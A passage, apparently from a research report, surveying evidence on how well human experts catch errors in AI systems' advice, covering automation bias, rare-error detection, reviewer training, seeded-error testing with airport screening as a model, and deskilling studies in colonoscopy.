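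A larger study in dermatology found that doctors could also resist persuasive explanations of wrong diagnoses. Researchers led by Orson Xu of Columbia University's biomedical informatics department tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, with an AI system that explained its diagnoses. According to the department's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21% when the system was wrong and gave an explanation. The physicians' accuracy held steady, although they deferred more if they saw the system's answer before forming their own. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Xu attributes the difference to experts' ability to check an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. General knowledge about AI may protect less, since Sánchez cites a trial in which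 wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

### When the results contradict the AI system

Reviewers who miss a mistake might still discover it later from the outcome. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they were doctors. Each participant decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

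In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not the AI system had labelled them "highly sensitive" to it. Doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both. If they had relied on the outcomes they saw, they would have treated more of the patients without the "highly sensitive" label.

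In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

When doctors in the first experiment followed the labels, the labels looked accurate. At the doctors' average rates of treatment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, simply because more of them received the drug. To notice the error, a doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. The error was easier to notice in the second experiment, because patients in both groups recovered equally often. But most patients recovered anyway, and people who treat often and see many recoveries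 tend to credit the treatment.

Vinas and colleagues caution that the task was artificial. The disease was invented, the doctors had no patient histories, and nobody told them whether the AI system had passed any tests. They may have assumed it had, as doctors do with an approved protocol. Even so, a hospital should not expect individual doctors to discover a bad classification from their own cases. An auditor would have a better chance with outcomes for many patients, including some whom doctors treated against the system's advice.

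### Courts, audits and software

Experts also miss many errors in human work, so AI is only part of the problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises two trials of scientific peer review. In one, 221 reviewers for a medical journal each found an average of two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript. In the other, 203 reviewers caught about a third of the ten major errors in a paper, and 68% failed to notice that its conclusions did not follow from its results.

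Courts can also miss errors when they review default judgments, which they enter against people who do not respond to a claim. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 100 debt cases that a California court had approved. They found errors that should have required amendment in 37, inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum in four, and major defects that should have prevented judgment in another four. The court's research attorneys have only a few minutes per case to check about a dozen legal requirements.

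Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students up to ten minutes to review each such case. Some had an AI assistant that reported whether each requirement was met and quoted the relevant passages from the court file. These students were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that involved long searches through documents, where the quotations saved the most work. But when time ran out, the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied. This may have lowered the unaided students' scores, because they worked more slowly and would have been counted as missing some defects they never reached.

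The evidence from auditing concerns the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) had highly experienced auditors write about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest professional skills. The auditors then saw a client's aggressive valuation assumption and advice from a specialist who rightly questioned it. The specialist's conclusion was always the same, but in some versions the specialist had relied heavily on AI. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills, which were often digital, gave the AI-heavy advice less weight and were more willing to accept the client's figure. Those who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice.

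So an auditor's false overrides can depend on how secure they feel, even when the quality of the advice stays the same. Because the specialist was right every time, the experiment doesn't show whether the more secure auditors had become better at judging AI-supported advice or just more willing to accept it. An employer that tries to reduce false overrides by building trust in AI could also lower the catch rate.

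In software, reviewers often skip part of the check. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people who use AI to write code. 25% said they read every line before running it, while 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, since one bug in a year of work would count. People who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs, though they may also have had easier code to check.

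AI-written code reviews do not necessarily help programmers find the most serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received such reviews. They found more minor problems, but they did not find additional serious ones or save time. The reviews had shifted their attention to different parts of the code.

In a small experiment reported in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), reviewers of AI-generated research found many more errors when they had better access to the evidence. Researchers took a paper written from an AI agent's work and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Four people had an hour to find them using the paper and the code, and together they found only one of the inserted errors. Four others could also question a second AI agent, which had access to the full research record, and they found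 an average of 3.5 errors each. The system's developers ran the test themselves, and eight people are too few for a reliable estimate. Still, the first group's result suggests that an expert who has only an hour to approve an agent's finished report may miss errors in it.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a good AI system would make. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 30% of the main mammography set in 2023 and in about half of the cases given to the radiology residents. Research on visual search suggests that experts would find a smaller share of the errors if errors were rarer.

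Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to radiologists who expected to find cancer.

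When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many misses to searchers deciding that nothing is there before they have examined the whole image. Evans and colleagues think that caution about rare events is usually sensible and causes problems only in artificial tasks such as screening. They acknowledge that their clinic and laboratory sessions differed in other ways, but doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real.

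The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes laboratory experiments in which researchers had people work in pairs, made them answer more slowly and tried several other remedies. People found more of the rare targets only when researchers mixed in short bursts of trials where targets were common and gave feedback on those trials. This also produced more false alarms.

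Nobody in these experiments was looking for an AI system's mistakes, so applying the results to reviewers is an inference. The inference is strongest when reviewers scan an image or a long document for something that is usually absent, and weaker when they follow a fixed procedure, such as looking up every case that a legal brief cites.

If reviewers behave like the radiologists, better AI systems will make their job harder, because reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors and each false override will do more harm relative to the few errors they catch. In the clinic, the radiologists flagged 70% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy mammograms. In the laboratory, they flagged 88% and 27%. They were therefore about 3.5 times as likely to flag a cancer as a healthy mammogram in the clinic, and about 3.3 times as likely in the laboratory. To reduce errors, someone reviewing an AI system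 would need a ratio above 1 if half of its outputs were wrong, and above 99 if 1% were wrong. Many false alarms are tolerable in screening because a flagged mammogram leads to further tests before anyone treats the patient. When a reviewer's override takes effect immediately, there is no further check to catch a false alarm.

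## What training do reviewers need, and does it work?

Doctors who have taken a course on language models still follow wrong advice from them. Reviewers seem to learn more from seeing an AI system's mistakes in practice than from warnings about them, although the best evidence comes from engineering students using a simulator. Employers also have to test reviewers after the course, but a short test gives only a rough idea of how many errors someone will catch.

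### Three trials in Lahore

Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan ran three randomised trials with doctors who had already taken a course on using language models. The doctors diagnosed up to six written cases, and experts scored their reasoning. According to the first trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), doctors earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each, choosing the best one and proposing next steps.

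*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the first trial, which began in December 2024. All 60 doctors first had at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating the output. They could all use their usual sources, and one group could also consult the model. Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points, and the two groups took about the same time. But the model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

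Every doctor in the Lahore trial had taken the course, so the trial measured how much the model helped trained doctors, not what the course added. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier American trial, tested 50 doctors without special training and found that access to GPT-4 hardly raised their scores (the 76% against 74% mentioned earlier). The larger gain in Lahore suggests that training helped, but comparing the two trials is risky. The Lahore doctors without AI scored far lower than their American counterparts, so the model had more room to help, and it was also a newer version.

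The second trial tested what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. All could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for those with sound advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. They also chose the right diagnosis less often (76.1% of cases against 90.5%).

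The average understates the damage the errors did. Half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, so if its doctors matched the other group on those, they lost about 28 points on each flawed case. Only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

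The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It can't show whether training helps, because it included no untrained doctors, who might have lost twice as much or no more. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether doctors did worse with the flawed advice than they would have done unaided. The trial was small, too; the plan in its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), was for 50 doctors, which the researchers thought enough to detect a difference of eight points.

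The third trial tested cues shown to doctors at the moment of decision. For *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 72 trained doctors. Participants needed at least ten hours of structured training with hands-on practice, according to DecenTrialz, a site that lists clinical trials. The doctors could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was an average of ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

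The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light seems the more likely reason for the gain, because it gave a second opinion on each case. A benchmark figure could even do harm, since an advertised accuracy of 96% may have made participants in the Marburg trial doubt themselves. But the traffic light helps only if the other models detect the mistake. That was reasonably likely here, because the researchers had planted the errors in the recommendations. If ChatGPT had made a mistake itself and all three models had made the same one, the light would have been green, giving doctors another reason to accept the mistake.

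The results also don't show that the cues recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the second trial, because that trial involved different doctors and an older model. But the gain does suggest that the doctors still had room to improve after their training.

### Comparing trained and untrained people

Few experiments have compared trained with untrained users. In a large one with management consultants, trained users did worse than untrained users when the AI system was wrong.

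*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports this experiment with 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview, in videos and documents, of how to use it well. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, a task that suited the model. Graders scored their work 4.38 out of ten without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the overview, so the overview helped a little.

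The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss their significance.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Coherence score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.86 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.90 | 31 minutes |
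| GPT-4 and overview | 60.0% | 7.33 | 26 minutes |

By a rough calculation, a gap as large as that between the last two groups would arise by chance about one time in twelve if the overview made no difference. So the evidence that it did harm is only suggestive, but there is no sign that it helped people catch the model's mistake. The group with the most wrong answers also wrote the most coherent recommendations, which would have made a manager's review harder. The overview taught users to get more out of the model, but a reviewer needs to learn when to distrust it.

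*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposes an onboarding phase to teach people when to defer to an AI system. People answer example cases, then learn whether they and the system were right. The method chooses these cases using a mathematical model of how people judge a new case by its similarity to earlier ones.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested a similar kind of onboarding on two tasks. The first was spotting traffic lights in images, which people and the AI system each did with about 79% accuracy. People who used the system without onboarding were 77.2% accurate, and onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4%. Showing people further recommendations about when to rely on the system made them slower but no more accurate. Onboarding had no effect on accuracy in the second task, answering multiple-choice questions,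 where the system was about 20 points better than people.

This may be because people could turn the first lesson into a simple rule, trusting their own eyes when an image was clear and asking the AI system when it was blurred. A person who does not know the subject of an exam question has no such rule, even if they know the system's record well.

Using an AI system does not by itself teach people to recognise when it misleads them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They evidently knew that it had changed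 their minds, but the students whose accuracy fell gave no sign of knowing that their answers had got worse. The researchers recommend that teachers go through such cases with students afterwards.

Subject knowledge may protect reviewers from an AI system's errors even if they have no training in AI. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians with no formal education in AI to assess children's records, sometimes with an AI system that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the system was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training were right 67% of the time, while those still in training were never right. Judging by the published percentages, this comparison rests on only ten decisions, six by the first group and four by the second. It therefore adds only a little to the evidence from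 the radiology residents, who also resisted bad estimates better when they had more training in their own subject. Employers should not expect a course on AI to make up for missing expertise.

### Practising with a system that fails

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. Experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology support a less pessimistic view. Warning people had little effect, but experiencing a failure made the same kind of error less common, though it did not eliminate it.

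Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check the system. One group then practised with an aid that worked perfectly. The other group practised with an aid that failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told these students how many faults they had detected.

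In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had encountered such failures during practice. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the groups did about equally well: 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practice group missed it. The warned students had learned from one failure during the test what the warning had not taught them. Practice lets reviewers learn this before a mistake affects a real patient or client.

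Practice with missed alarms made students watch more closely for them, but it did not make them check diagnoses more carefully. For the last fault in the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students followed that diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no extra checking while the aid reported no faults.

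In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used the same simulation to study how 88 students responded to wrong diagnoses from the aid. All the students had passed a test of finding and managing faults without it. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and it gave all of them one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had seen only correct diagnoses until then followed the final wrong one, compared with two of the 44 who had seen an earlier error. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in between made no significant difference.

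The experiment also showed why an employer cannot judge a review by checking which documents the reviewer opened. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to refute it. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned them, four of the five seemed to have been barely aware of what they had looked at. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

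The participants were students working on faults with definite answers, and the researchers tested them within hours of the failures. The experiments do not show how long the benefit lasts or whether it extends to a lawyer checking a brief or a doctor checking a denial of treatment. Still, unlike the Lahore trials, they compared people who had experienced failures with people who had only heard about them.

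### A syllabus for reviewers

A course based on this evidence would cover the system's known error patterns, checking statements against their sources, practice at finding deliberately planted errors, refusing or referring a case, and recording reasons. No trial has tested such a course as a whole, so support for it comes from results for separate parts and some recommendations from clinical reviews. The earlier example of a health insurer whose AI system recommends paying or denying claims can illustrate each part.

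The insurer's doctors should start with errors the system has made on the insurer's own claims. Auditors can sort these by type and separate false statements from omissions, since the Berlin students who learned to watch for one kind of failure did not check more carefully for the other. The doctors should also learn which inputs are more likely to lead to errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients by ultrasound. The AI system's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. An average accuracy figure would have been little help to operators judging the scan in front of them. For the insurer, the equivalent might be a hospital that sends poorly scanned records.

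To check a claim at its source, a reviewer finds the statements a decision depends on and reads the original documents behind them. For the drug denial described earlier, the doctor would look through old prescriptions and letters for evidence that the patient had already tried the cheaper drug. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, recommends "structured contradiction checks" of this kind, along with an independent first judgement. The trainer can ask what a document implies for the claim, so that the doctor has to think about what it says. Asking the doctor to copy out a date or a dose would not be enough, because people can write down figures without taking them in, as Bainbridge noted of operators' logs.

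The doctors then need practice on seeded errors. The same sepsis review recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. A trainer could mix seeded errors with correct recommendations and reveal the right answer after each decision. The correct recommendations are essential because, if every case contained an error, doctors could score full marks by rejecting everything and would learn a habit that produces false overrides at work. The mix should include errors of omission and wrong answers that the AI system explains persuasively.

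Some practice cases should have no answer in the file, so that the right response is to refuse to sign or to refer the case. A doctor might refuse because the record is missing, or refer a claim for a rare cancer drug to an oncologist. For hospitals, the sepsis review suggests a pause, or "diagnostic time-out", when the AI system's output conflicts with the patient's condition. The thyroid review recommends a route to expert review and a rule that the system give no answer for unsupported types of input. Doctors will learn to guess unless trainers treat a justified referral as a success.

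Doctors should practise recording reasons that someone else can check. "Disagree with AI" is of little use to an auditor, while "letter of 3 March shows eight weeks on the cheaper drug" identifies the evidence and the error. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. An auditor can then count how often the system turned a right answer into a wrong one, and how often it turned a wrong answer into a right one.

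Reviewers may also need to learn to reject a passable draft. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written teaching materials at a university, recommends that institutions train tutors to revise the prompt and regenerate the material instead of approving the first version. It also recommends logging the time tutors spend on each item and the changes they make, so that the course team notices if they start checking less carefully.

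### How general AI courses differ

Most courses on AI cover a wider subject than reviewing its decisions, and they don't measure how many errors participants catch. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports large gains in participants' average ratings for detecting hallucinations (up 1.20 points) and verifying AI output (up 1.00). The largest gain was in crediting AI assistance properly, which rose from 2.12 to 4.12. Every assignment included a standard template for giving that credit, but the template doesn't help participants find invented sources. Ratings before and after a course mostly show how confident people have become.

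People can learn that they should check AI output without learning to check it well. In a survey reported in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying the output of generative AI, but they reported less growth in their ability to judge its accuracy. In interviews, some described sensible methods, such as redoing calculations, running code and returning to original sources. One student consulted authoritative sources but still had little confidence in judging the result.

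People can also be too confident in their checking. On one problem in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' confidence in their checking averaged 80.0%, but only 47.8% of their answers were correct. The paper recommends exposing people to AI failures in training so that they learn how reliable their own checks are.

Courses for professionals often have the same limits. The 20-hour course in the second Lahore trial included critical evaluation, but its published outline looks more like a literacy course than practice on seeded errors. Law firms such as Sullivan & Cromwell have made AI training modules compulsory, and an employer may need such courses to meet a legal duty of AI literacy, but completing one does not show that someone can find a false citation in a 40-page brief. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends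 teaching young pathologists about AI's limits early and then following up, because they are the most vulnerable to over-reliance. For the follow-up to be useful, a hospital has to measure their performance at work.

### How airports test their screeners

Airports have measured this kind of performance for years. Security officers who examine X-rays of baggage almost never see a real bomb, so employers cannot judge their skill from ordinary work. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

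Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how threat image projection worked at one European airport. The software inserted false threats into the images of about 2.9% of bags. An officer who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was false. If it was, the officer examined the bag again without the false image. Otherwise, staff inspected the bag further. Officers knew that the system was monitoring them. The airport replaced at least 10% of the false images each year. EU rules prescribe extra training for officers who score below a threshold.

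The method measures how many threats each officer finds and gives officers feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. It also makes threats less rare, which should make officers less likely to miss them.

A test is useful only if it predicts performance on real threats. It was unclear whether tests with false images did so. Officers at one airport thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic, and earlier research had found a modest correlation between detecting false threats and detecting real ones in one data set and none in another. Buser and colleagues compared 728 officers' results on about 1.2 million false threats, shown over four years, with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more false threats were also more likely to find the real items.

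An employer could adapt the method to AI output by planting errors in a reviewer's normal queue. The main danger is that a planted error could end up in a patient's record or a court filing. As at the airport, the software would have to reveal the error as soon as the reviewer responds, restore the original output and ask the reviewer to check it again. It would be safer to mix copies of closed cases into the queue and block their release. This works less well where reviewers would recognise an old case or could tell from its date that it was a test.

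If the errors in a test are too easy to spot, nearly everyone scores highly and the test cannot separate good reviewers from weak ones. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items representative of what officers have to find. For AI output, the best source is real errors that auditors have already found, because errors a trainer invents may not resemble the system's own.

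The airport's version recorded only whether officers found the false threats, so it could not measure false alarms. Employers' tests for reviewers should also include outputs known to be correct and count how often reviewers wrongly override them.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors. That is 90%, but the true catch rate, meaning the share they would catch over a very long run of similar errors, could be quite different. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of catching at least 18 out of 20 is:

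190*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰

The three terms are the chances of catching exactly 18, 19 and 20 errors. When *p* is 68.3%, they add up to 2.5%, so a reviewer who misses nearly a third of all errors would still catch 18 or more about one time in 40. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 98.8% would catch 18 or fewer about one time in 40. These two rates are the ends of the 95% confidence interval, so the result is compatible with a true catch rate from about 68% to 99%.

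More seeded errors narrow the range, but slowly:

| Errors caught | Observed catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 94% |

Many people will wrongly pass or fail a short test. If the insurer requires doctors to catch at least 18 of 20 errors, about a third of those with a true catch rate of 90% will fail, and about a fifth of those with a true rate of 80% will pass. These figures hold only if the errors are equally hard to catch and one result does not affect the next. If the errors vary in difficulty, a doctor who happens to get easy ones will look better than they are.

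Buser and colleagues examined the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation that reflects real differences between officers instead of chance. They found that about 100 false threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, provided that officers found fewer than 90% of the threats on average. They advise a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result has consequences for the officer, such as compulsory retraining.

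A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data, predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes *k* times as long:

*r*₂ = *kr*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the reliability of the original test and *r*₂ that of the longer one. If a test with 100 false threats has a reliability of 0.7, an officer would need to see about 170 for a reliability of 0.8 and about 390 for 0.9. These figures may not hold for other work, because reliability depends on how much reviewers differ in skill. But a doctor who reviews 50 proposed denials a day, 3% of which contain seeded errors, would take more than three months to see even 100 of the seeded denials.

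False overrides require a different calculation, because the acceptable rate may be very low. By the earlier calculation, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors of a system that is wrong 1% of the time must keep the false override rate below 0.6%. To be 95% confident of this, the insurer would have to see about 500 correct outputs with no false overrides. The same doctor sees that many in about ten days. Without seeding anything, the insurer can have a second doctor check every override to see which were mistaken.

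### When the model changes

Airport screeners must obtain certification at the start of their careers and renew it later, according to CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security. The defence company QinetiQ offers a British test, the *National X-ray Competency Test*, for initial training and later checks. It covers prohibited items, everyday items and general knowledge, and its images change every year to reflect new threats.

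An AI system's errors can change much faster, because a developer may replace the model overnight. A reviewer who has learned to look for invented citations may not notice when a new model cites real cases that don't support its claims. The new model may make fewer errors and still be harder to review, because its errors are rarer and reviewers are looking for the old ones. The Berlin experiments give some reason to expect this, since students' vigilance about one type of failure did not carry over to another.

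Before a new model goes live, the insurer should run the old and new versions on the same closed claims and have doctors classify the differences. If the new version makes different kinds of error, trainers should add examples to the practice cases and the test. Reviewers can then practise on the new examples and retake the test. A change that affects only speed or layout may need just a brief check, although a new layout can hide evidence that reviewers used to see.

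Frequent model updates make it hard to test individual reviewers. If the developer replaces the model every two months and a doctor needs three months to see 100 seeded errors, the insurer will never have a reliable score for that doctor on the current version. It can still estimate the department's average catch rate. If 20 doctors each review five seeded errors, the insurer has 100 results within a few days, though it learns little about any one doctor. For individual scores, the insurer could set aside a few hours for a longer test on closed claims, or ask the developer to keep the old version available until reviewers are ready for the new one.

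## Do experts lose the skill to review when AI does the work?

AI could make people worse at checking its work in three ways. Experts may lose skills they no longer practise (deskilling), beginners may never acquire those skills, and experts with sound judgement may stop trusting their own judgement. In each case the reviewer accepts output they should have rejected, but the remedies differ. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. So far, the evidence that experienced doctors lose skills is weaker than the evidence that beginners learn less when AI does their work.

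### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this rate to examine how doctors who regularly worked with AI performed without it.

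In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy. They were in a trial where the date determined whether the system was on, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

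A change in the patients is harder to rule out. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. But the records lacked a reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases, so the researchers could not fully account for who came off the waiting lists. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped them tell whether doctors were hurrying.

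The results with AI switched on are a further reason for doubt. An earlier randomised trial found that this device raised detection by about a fifth. With similar patients and equally careful doctors, the rate with AI should have been about 34%, but it was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved alone a few months before. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less thorough whether the AI was on or off. The largest fall was at the centre with the highest initial rate (39.7%), and an unusually high figure tends to drop back towards the average anyway.

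Even if the doctors did get worse, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue that the passage of time cannot explain the fall. They suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths. A lapse in attention would matter to patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. Three of the researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to critics, published alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that shares the study's title.

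### Later studies in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors after they had worked with AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. This measure does not require a laboratory to confirm what the growth was.

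| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. Of the six experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse. The experienced group's results are compatible with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret, because these doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the last period and some performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that period.

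Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it. They may have largely ignored it and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

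In Japan, a study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years likewise found no decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, while those with low rates stayed about the same. Ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study did not assign patients at random, so this too may reflect differences between patients. But it shows why a hospital should not judge its doctors' skill by the adenoma rate alone. In the Polish study, too, the number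 of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall, though there were few of them.

### What beginners learn with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. The 52 participants knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

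Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them on their own. The AI group was only about two minutes faster, a difference that chance could explain.

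The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant:

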